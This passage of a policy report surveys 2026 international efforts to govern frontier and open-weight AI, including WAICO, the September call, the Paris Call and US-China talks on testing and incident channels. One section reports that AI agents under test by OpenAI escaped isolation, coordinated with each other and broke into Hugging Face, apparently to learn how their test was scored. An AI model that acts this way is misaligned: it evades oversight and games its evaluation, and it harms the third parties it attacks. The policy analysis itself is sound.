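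Xi promised to help poorer countries so as to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". His most concrete offer was 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. If China gave them only to the other 37 signatories, each would receive about 27 places a year. That could help a ministry set up a small technical team but would not train a country's workforce. China also plans cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

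The founding members have their own reasons for joining. Kazakhstan wanted to exchange good practice and narrow its technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Russia develops its own language models, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian products and skills abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). Neither country's goals depend on open weights. At the conference, the argument that openness helps developing countries came mainly from Xi and Guterres rather than from those countries' own leaders.

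Membership does not commit a country to Chinese technology either. Kazakhstan has also joined the AI Opportunity Partnership, which promotes "trusted" cooperation and light regulation. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for the country in both Washington and Shanghai (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*). For a country without a frontier AI company, belonging to both groups is a sensible way to avoid relying on one supplier.

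### Dependence on Chinese companies

Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. Having a downloaded copy limits this dependence, but a ministry that builds its services around Kimi K3 will want the next version, and Moonshot decides whether to release it. Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to the country's best models.

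A ministry without enough chips would also have to pay a host to run the model, perhaps Moonshot itself, and would give up much of the control that open weights offer. Chinese labs have a commercial interest in this arrangement. Graylin reports that they earn little at home from running text models and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Smaller open models would give many countries more independence than Moonshot's flagship does.

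Political influence is a further concern. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, uses Taiwan to test Xi's promise to respect cultural diversity. Taiwan is training a language model on local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to rely less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine that Beijing would support the project. Graylin describes sceptics who fear that cooperating with China on "safety" could lend legitimacy to its rules on political content.

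Loke offers a more favourable interpretation. She thinks China sees openness as a long-term strategy of sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as weights, and expects both China and its partners to benefit. China's interest in wide adoption supports her view, since cutting off users would damage the reputation it is trying to build. But a government planning ten years ahead cannot be sure that this interest will last.

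### The missing democracies

No major Western democracy has signed the agreement. Magliveras thinks that the EU has little reason to join because it already has binding rules, and that WAICO's promoters were aiming mainly at Asia and Africa. India, which hosted the New Delhi summit, has not signed either. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, in February 2026.

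These absences limit what WAICO could do about dangerous releases. If its members agreed on a test and China enforced it at home, the test could cover Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. That would be a considerable achievement, but the test would not cover Mistral, Meta or OpenAI, and Chinese companies might object to a burden their competitors did not share.

Graylin describes two interpretations of the organisation. In one, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the other, WAICO's training and technology programmes complement a fund that Guterres has proposed for the same needs. Graylin thinks the first interpretation is right about China's intentions and the second is right about WAICO's work. He therefore advises Western governments to take part in technical discussions, perhaps as observers. He thinks a boycott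 would let China lead in providing the help that developing countries want most.

### Who could write a safety test

The articles that Magliveras describes contain no safety duties for developers. The Chinese foreign ministry plans to concentrate on practical cooperation and training, according to Cao and Sun. The lack of duties has more to do with politics than with a shortage of expertise. Triolo describes a network of Chinese institutes that already test advanced models. At the conference, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a system for testing a model's abilities, safety and tool use throughout its development. The laboratory's OpenCompass platform includes hundreds of benchmarks.

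Yi Zeng, who chaired one of the Bletchley Park roundtables, now leads an institute in Beijing that studies catastrophic risks. These groups could help WAICO decide which dangers to test for and how. Tests of open-weight models would also have to cover hostile fine-tuning.

Independence would be harder to secure than technical skill. The Shanghai AI Laboratory receives government support and develops its own open-weight models, so it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions.

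Several people at the conference told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. This was the most concrete opening for cooperation he encountered. But the conversations were private, and the people he spoke to doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

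### BRICS and APEC

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, issued a statement on global AI governance in 2025. Magliveras cites a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS. Among BRICS members, Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran have signed the WAICO agreement, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not among the 37 named signatories. The Emirates' absence is notable because their Falcon models are open-weight.

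China has presented BRICS as a channel for cooperation on open AI. In June 2026, a Chinese official named Zhou told China Daily that the country had "vigorously developed an open-source and open ecosystem" and rejected closed development and technological monopolies. He was describing China's policy, which the other BRICS members may not fully share.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies, including the United States and China. Before its leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, participants in the accompanying business summit issued a "Shenzhen Initiative". They asked APEC to create a responsible, safe and controllable system of AI governance that would promote "open, inclusive" development, according to Vedomosti's *Участники саммита АТЭС призвали создать систему управления ИИ* (2026).

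The business leaders connected safety with openness more closely than WAICO's members did, by presenting safe governance as a way to achieve open development. But they proposed no test, and "open" may refer to markets rather than models, since they asked for fewer trade barriers in the same document.

The Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda reported in *Страны АТЭС подписали договор о развитии ИИ-технологий на благо людей* that the APEC leaders then adopted their own AI text. It called the text a treaty with uniform rules, which is doubtful because APEC normally works through voluntary commitments. The brief article says the leaders promised to use AI above all to raise living standards, and it does not mention open models or checks before their release.

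## The leaders' calls of September and November 2026

Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026. The text calls for mandatory testing of frontier models, which WAICO's agreement lacks. The leaders of three WAICO founding members, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also signed it. On 9 November, France brought governments and companies together in support of a second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

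### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

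The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The initiators of the September call cited this attack to show that action was urgent, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian article that draws on Politico. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported in November that rogue agents had tried to hack other businesses and governments, sometimes successfully.

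The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed, so the case raised more questions about how companies test models internally than about what they publish.

### The September call

The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister signed it. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Spain, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. Five of the ten founding members of the testing network are represented, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

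The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. No summit declaration uses a word as strong as "mandatory". But the leaders did not promise to pass laws, so a company could make testing mandatory for its own staff and still be free to change the rule. The EU already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. A government without such a law would have to pass one to make testing a legal requirement.

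The leaders also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, evaluators need to fine-tune the model as an attacker might, not just send it questions through a website. This requires either the weights or a service that lets evaluators train the model on the developer's machines. The leaders did not specify this kind of access or say whether publishing weights counts as deployment.

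Second, the leaders ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Earlier in the text, they say oversight should grow "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A government that relies on open-weight models could cite this sentence against any limit on publishing them. One worried about cyberattacks could answer that shared evaluation also narrows the gap, since it lets poorer countries judge a model before adopting it. The call supports both arguments, and the leaders do not say which should take priority.

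### An institution that convenes states

The most ambitious request is for UN member states to explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

These are elements of the fourth and fifth steps of the five-step scale, but the leaders only asked governments to explore them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. Crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, which falls short of the fourth step. According to DCNews, the signatories did not ask anyone to stop or slow down research.

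A meeting could still be useful if the first model to cross a threshold were closed. Based on the lags measured so far, governments would have roughly three to eight months to prepare before an open-weight model caught up. But if the developer published that first model's weights, the states would meet after anyone could download them. To avoid this, the institution would have to learn about the model before its release. One precedent is the EU's rule that developers must notify the Commission when a model will cross its compute threshold, but the September call does not specify who would report to the institution or when.

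Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he personally preferred a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump's reluctance about the UN. The comparison with the nuclear agency works better before a model's weights are published than after, because inspectors could visit the few data centres that train frontier models but could not count the copies of a published file.

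UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call, including its proposed institution. The same day, the UN's scientific panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, which has no power to demand information from them.

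### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron, who had also hosted the 2025 summit, held the November meeting with about 50 participants, at the Élysée Palace and by video. The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the September call among the efforts it builds on.

| | September call | Paris Call |
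|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Common framework, independent evaluation, public repository of results |
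| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | Early warnings and reports of serious incidents |
| Interrupting a model | Not mentioned | Developers set up ways to do it |
| Capability thresholds | A new institution would convene states when a model crosses one; none set | No shared limits |

Reports differ on the number of companies because some counted participants and others counted signatories. Seven companies took part in the meeting, according to the Élysée communiqué summarised in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Ten signed the declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists them from a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gives the same names. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

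Japan's status is similarly unclear. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists it among the first governments to endorse the text, but the other accounts list it only as a participant. Britain and Sierra Leone also took part without signing. Of the six governments that signed, only France had not been represented in September. The Paris Call therefore expanded the September group mainly by adding companies.

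Among these companies, Mistral and Cohere publish model weights, OpenAI has done so with gpt-oss, and Hugging Face distributes other companies' models. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, nor did any of the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models.

The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response, although 16 companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul. The more unusual feature of the Paris Call is that governments and companies signed the same text and accepted different duties under it.

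### Testing before publication

The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should build on existing work, including the international testing network's. According to ABC Color, evaluations will focus especially on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and will publish what they know about the models' abilities, limitations and risks.

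This commitment works almost as well for an open-weight model as for a closed one if the evaluation comes before publication and includes hostile fine-tuning.

The signatories will also publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This could help with choosing a baseline, which has been a problem in every attempt to measure marginal risk. If the repository showed what each downloadable model could already do, a developer and its critics could at least start from the same figures. They might still lack the most important figures, because governments and companies are likely to treat detailed results on biological weapons or cyberattacks as sensitive. The repository would also be incomplete if the developers of the strongest open-weight models did not contribute to it.

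### Warnings and incident reports

The Paris signatories agreed to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study a dedicated international mechanism for this work.

An early warning can help defenders use the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. If Anthropic found that a new closed model could break into a common type of hospital software, it could immediately warn the software's maintainers and the other signatories. Once a dangerous model's weights are published, a warning cannot recall them, but it can still persuade hosting sites to remove the model and careful users to stop running it.

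Incident reporting depends more on outsiders once a model's weights are published. OpenAI could examine its own systems to work out what had happened in July, but a developer would have no such records for a model that others had downloaded. A reporting system that covers open weights therefore needs reports from victims, security firms and hosting companies, and they need some way to identify the model involved.

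Governments also plan to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. For an open release, an employee who thinks the company has skipped a safety test has to report it before the weights are published, and the government has to act before then too.

### Interrupting a model

The developers' promise to set up ways to interrupt their models is the Paris commitment least suited to open weights. Once the weights are published, the promise's effect depends on where each copy runs.

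A developer can shut down the copies on its own servers. A cloud company can stop the copies it hosts, whether or not the developer asks it to. Hugging Face can only prevent new downloads from its site. When people run the model on their own machines, only they can stop it, unless the police seize the machines or someone cuts the machines' power or network connection. A developer could add a remote shutdown function to the software it supplies with the weights, but users could remove it or run the weights with other software.

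Interruption can reach more copies of a very large model than of a small one. Many organisations that want to use Kimi K3, for example, have to rent it from a host. If the main hosts acted together, they could stop much of its use within hours. But they would probably stop law-abiding users first, while a well-funded attacker with its own hardware carried on. This partial control also weakens as smaller models catch up.

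Read strictly, the commitment that a company must be able to interrupt its model rules out publishing the weights, because the company cannot interrupt copies that others have downloaded. The commitment could also be read to cover only the copies that the company runs itself. Mistral and Cohere probably had this narrower reading in mind, since nothing in the reports suggests that either company agreed to stop publishing weights. On that reading, an open-weight developer could fully meet the commitment even if most of its model's users ran copies that the developer could not interrupt.

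A shutdown mechanism would not have been enough for the closed models in the July attack either. OpenAI could stop its own agents, but it did not identify them until a week after the attack had ended. This commitment therefore depends on monitoring and early warning, which publishing model weights also weakens.

### Who pays for the damage

Policymakers who signed in Paris promised to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They want to protect victims and give companies legal certainty.

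Responsibility is especially hard to assign for open weights. A French company might publish a model, a programmer in a second country might remove its safeguards, a host in a third might run it, and the victim might live in a fourth. If the law made the original developer pay for misuse it could have foreseen, the developer would have a strong reason to test before release whether fine-tuning could remove the safeguards. It might also decide not to publish, and small developers without insurance would probably be the first to stop. If only the attacker were liable, developers would owe nothing for publishing weights, but victims would often have nobody able to compensate them.

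The Paris signatories postponed this choice. It could eventually influence open releases more than the interruption duty does, because liability for a model can continue after its developer has lost control of it.

### No mention of open weights

Neither the September call nor the preamble of the Paris Call mentions open weights or open-source models. The accounts of the Paris Call's commitments in ABC Color, A Haber and Global News do not mention them either, and none reports that a signatory explained the omission. In remarks reported by DCNews, Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, talk about human control and the form of a new institution.

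The calls probably did not question open release because the leaders were reacting to agents that had escaped control during tests, which had little to do with who may download a model. A diplomatic reason is also plausible. Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face might have refused to sign a text that questioned open release, as might governments that hope to build on open models. But no signatory is known to have given this reason.

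The omission makes it easier to avoid the commitments. Both calls concern frontier models, and the September call does not define the term. The publisher of an open-weight model that is less capable than the best closed models could say that neither call applies to it, and could say the same of the Seoul commitments.

### Plans for the G20 and beyond

Critics of the Paris Call focus on enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that the call would never work without regulators to follow it up. The Élysée's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The declaration remains open to new signatories.

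Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The day before, the UN's scientific panel published its second thematic brief, which does discuss open weights. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that countries can adapt existing open-weight models to local needs, often at modest cost, with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel thinks countries can avoid many of AI's risks this way while effective guardrails apply to frontier models before and during deployment. Like earlier UN texts, the brief presents open weights as a way to build capacity. Like the speakers at the Geneva dialogue, the panel also asks for safeguards that no developer can maintain on downloaded copies.

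The United Kingdom may pursue the subject further in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the Paris meeting remotely and offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. He plans to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions, advance international standards and encourage uses such as research on cancer and dementia. Støre had already said in September that he would like the G7 and the British G20 presidency to take up the call, because they are more focused than the UN.

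The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China are both members. Britain could start with common tests, which its institute has already run with American colleagues on Kimi K3. Common rules would be harder to agree on. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. The G20 works by consensus, so a single member could keep any mention of open weights out of its declaration.

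## The United States and China on open weights

The United States and China signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call, but a rule on releasing powerful open-weight models cannot work without them. Their institutions produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models that the UN panel counted for 2025. Their best models are also close in quality. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the leading American model was 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026.

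A rule that only one of the two countries followed would achieve little. In Raschka's December comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model was twelve weeks ahead of the best American one. Attackers could therefore still download the strongest open-weight model if only American companies held back, and they would lose at most twelve weeks of progress if only Chinese companies did.

Blocking websites doesn't help much either. In an essay for The Wire China, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who worked on the Singapore Consensus, point out that China bans Hugging Face. Even so, 41% of the models downloaded from the site come from Chinese companies.

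### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the Biden administration to monitor open weights for risks but not to restrict them for now. The Trump administration was more enthusiastic, and its 2025 AI Action Plan endorsed open models as important to innovation.

In 2026 the administration began to prepare for models with dangerous cyber skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which officials designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to these models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licences and does not directly mention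 testing. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, while the standards institute that houses CAISI, the government's testing centre, has only a consultative role. CAISI had already agreed with five large developers to test their models before release.

On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a three-page letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions on downloadable models. The number of signatories doubled to 50 within a day and came to include OpenAI and Google, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that wide distribution lets many developers help make models safer. He thought it more dangerous for a few companies and the government to control powerful closed models together.

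Anthropic was the only major American developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought to ban open-weight models. He preferred to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to punish foreign developers that distil Western models on a large scale.

All of these positions suit the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. The letter did not commit its signatories to release any models, and Mark Sullivan, who wrote the Fast Company article, doubts that they will publish much themselves, because frontier models are expensive and investors want a return.

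Eleven days after the letter, the White House showed the leading AI companies how it would carry out the June order. It has not published the framework, but *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relays details that unnamed people gave to American media. They said that before release, the government would test only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. American open-weight models were exempt, though officials might review them later if the models' abilities jumped. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), in the Japanese trade publication Cloud Watch, called this a strange place to draw the line.

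The exemption makes some sense while American open models trail the frontier, since closed models reach dangerous abilities first. But early access matters more for an open release than for a closed one, because the 30 days before publication may be the only chance to prevent harm.

### The dispute over Chinese models

US officials have worried more about who makes open-weight models than about what the models can do. American companies increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough for most work. Officials fear that these companies will come to depend on Chinese models, and they accuse Chinese developers of building them through distillation.

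In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, US officials considered using regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which relays an Axios report, adds that the Commerce Department had considered a harsher step the year before: putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the department had not done so over distillation.

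The newest idea is to require American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Three people told Reuters in November that the administration was considering this. Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported that it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives are separately investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI.

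Another approach is to offer an American alternative to Chinese open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests protecting leading labs from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This is one of the few American proposals that would both increase the supply of open models and require a check before release. The think tank admits that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

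As of late November, the United States had no general restriction on publishing model weights or on private companies' use of Chinese ones, but it was tightening its controls on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Limits on chips can slow the training of new models but do nothing about copies of models already released.

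### China's support for openness, and its limits

The Chinese government has long treated open models as part of its industrial strategy. These models spread AI through the economy quickly, and they soften the effect of American chip controls because developers can build on one another's work. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 strengthened the government's confidence in this approach. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity".

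China also regulates its developers more than the United States does. Models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, but according to Hajdari the rules do not cover changes made afterwards. That is a serious gap for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

Chinese officials have paid some attention to the risks of open models. Loke and Casper report that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A leading government-affiliated think tank also tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Neither step set a level of danger at which a company must keep its weights private. Loke expects the government to continue this way, banning clear misuse and experimenting with risk tiers and pre-release tests. He sees little reason for it to ban open models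 altogether.

In July 2026, however, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including some not yet released. Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to keep their weights private. They described Alibaba's decision to close some of its models as commercial.

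Graylin and colleagues give three possible explanations for the conflicting accounts: the labs did not know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the limits were narrower than a general move to closed models. Later events fit the last two explanations better than a general ban, since Z.AI published GLM-5.3 at the end of August and a newer Kimi model was the leading open-weight model in December.

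An export ban on a model would also prevent its open release, because a company cannot publish a file for anyone to download and also keep it from foreigners. Even a ban on only a few models could therefore mean that China withholds its most dangerous ones to protect a national advantage, without agreeing to any safety rule. Other countries would have no say in which models it withheld or when it lifted the ban.

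### What the governments have discussed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Some accounts of what they and their officials discussed come from only one side or from unconfirmed press reports.

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors | US media listed it on the Beijing agenda; no official confirmation |
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments announced it in September |
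| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | The US Treasury secretary said he expected it |
| Human control over military decisions that use AI | The US Treasury secretary said the presidents agreed on it; no written statement includes it |
| Limits on publishing model weights | No reported discussion |

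The Beijing agenda item is the closest the talks are known to have come to open weights. "Open-source tools" could mean downloadable models or ordinary hacking software. According to Loke and Casper, American media reported that the presidents would also discuss autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems.

On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, but kept chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said they had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان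 قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026). Such attackers are among the most likely to rely on downloaded models.

The White House announced the permanent dialogue and the incident channel on 25 September, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Arab48 pointed out that the White House did not explain who would run the channel or which incidents would qualify.

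Paul Triolo, the analyst who described China's testing institutes, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to alert each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve together. Both comments appear in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

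Bessent raised expectations on 10 November when he said the two sides would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the remark in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar summary. In principle, the exchange would cover models whose developers plan to publish the weights. But the American delegation would be discussing a check that its own government does not request for American open-weight models.

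The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that none of the written statements from the meeting included that agreement. At the APEC summit in the same city, Trump said that AI needed watching but rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

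Officials had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there is no confirmation that it took place. Three days before the scheduled date, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

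### The case for starting with open weights

Loke and Casper think open weights are an unusually promising place for the two countries to begin, mainly because they require little trust. If a Chinese developer claims that its open-weight model cannot help build a weapon, American officials can download the model and test it themselves. With a closed model, they have to take the developer's word or negotiate access to its servers. Chinese researchers can likewise download and test American open-weight models.

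Loke and Casper also argue that both governments want open models to flourish and would lose if one caused a disaster. A large attack using a downloaded model could turn the public in both countries against openness, which they call a "Chernobyl Moment". This shared interest is plausible but limited, since Beijing hopes that open models will weaken American chip controls, while Washington worries that Chinese ones will dominate the market. A disaster caused by a Chinese model might even help American competitors.

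Both countries already have people doing relevant work. CAISI tests Chinese open models for unsafe behaviour, and the Chinese think tank's study of coding models partly overlapped with that work. Loke and Casper therefore suggest a technical working group instead of a treaty. Policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers, would meet regularly to share their main concerns and methods. If that went well, they could write common standards for high-risk open-weight models and later discuss limits on dangerous capabilities in open and closed models.

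Graylin's conversations in Shanghai support the choice of subject. He found that Chinese regulators have little interest in scenarios where AI escapes human control. He expects more progress on stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. Such misuse is the main danger of publishing a capable model's weights.

Loke and Casper want the two governments to act soon because rules that each writes alone will be harder to reconcile later. The American testing framework, which appeared after their essay, is already an example of such rules. If Chinese officials now proposed a joint test for open-weight models, the White House would have to reconsider an exemption it has just given its own companies.

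### Safety standards as a trade weapon

Loke and Casper acknowledge that either government might be tempted to use safety standards against the other's companies. American officials have already considered cybersecurity warnings to make Chinese models less popular. On 20 November, Bessent said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). With security and competition so closely linked, Chinese officials would have trouble telling a sincere safety finding from a trade measure.

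Suppose the working group agreed that an open-weight model must resist attempts to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The Manhattan Institute says independent tests have found Chinese models far easier to trick than American ones, so the standard would count mainly against Chinese companies. It would address a real weakness, but anyone can fine-tune away an open model's safeguards, so a model that passed might be no safer in an attacker's hands. The test would give American companies a commercial advantage and do little to prevent serious misuse.

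China could abuse standards as well, for instance by including its rules on political content in a definition of safety. Its government could also call an export ban a safety measure when the aim is to keep a strong model for domestic companies.

Public weights help researchers in one country check the other's claims about a model. If CAISI reports that a Chinese open-weight model can break into a hospital network, Chinese researchers can run the same test on the same weights and publish their own result if it differs. But they need the exact test procedure, as the institutes' Llama tests showed. For the most dangerous abilities, neither government is likely to give the other its full set of test questions, because the questions could help an attacker or reveal what its experts know.

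Repeating a test can show whether a model passed, but not whether the test was a fair choice. A standard would be better evidence of a government's good faith if it also held back domestic companies. The American exemption for domestic open-weight models does not meet that condition, and neither would a Chinese standard that never delayed a Chinese release.

The problem is made worse because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, and the officials who lead it also handle tariffs. China threatened countermeasures over the November chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Either side could offer a safety concession in exchange for an economic one, then withdraw it if the trade talks went badly. A technical group that met separately would be somewhat better protected from this.

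### Inspection before and after release

The timing of inspection is a bigger problem for the proposal. Until a company publishes a model's weights, foreign officials have no more access to them than to those of a closed model. The easy verification that Loke and Casper value is therefore possible only once the release is irreversible. To stop the first truly dangerous open-weight model, American and Chinese officials would still need to trust the developer or each other.

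Inspecting a model after its release can still influence the next release. If developers had to publish their test results before the weights, researchers abroad could check those results as soon as the weights were out. A company that had understated its model's hacking ability, or had never tested a fine-tuned copy, would risk exposure within days, which would give it a reason to be honest. The requirement would not deter a company that did not care about its reputation abroad, and it would not help if a single release caused a disaster.

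Staged release would allow some checks to happen earlier. A working group could ask companies in both countries to leave time for tests between launching a model as a service and publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Testers would still need the developer's help to examine a fine-tuned copy, which again requires some trust.

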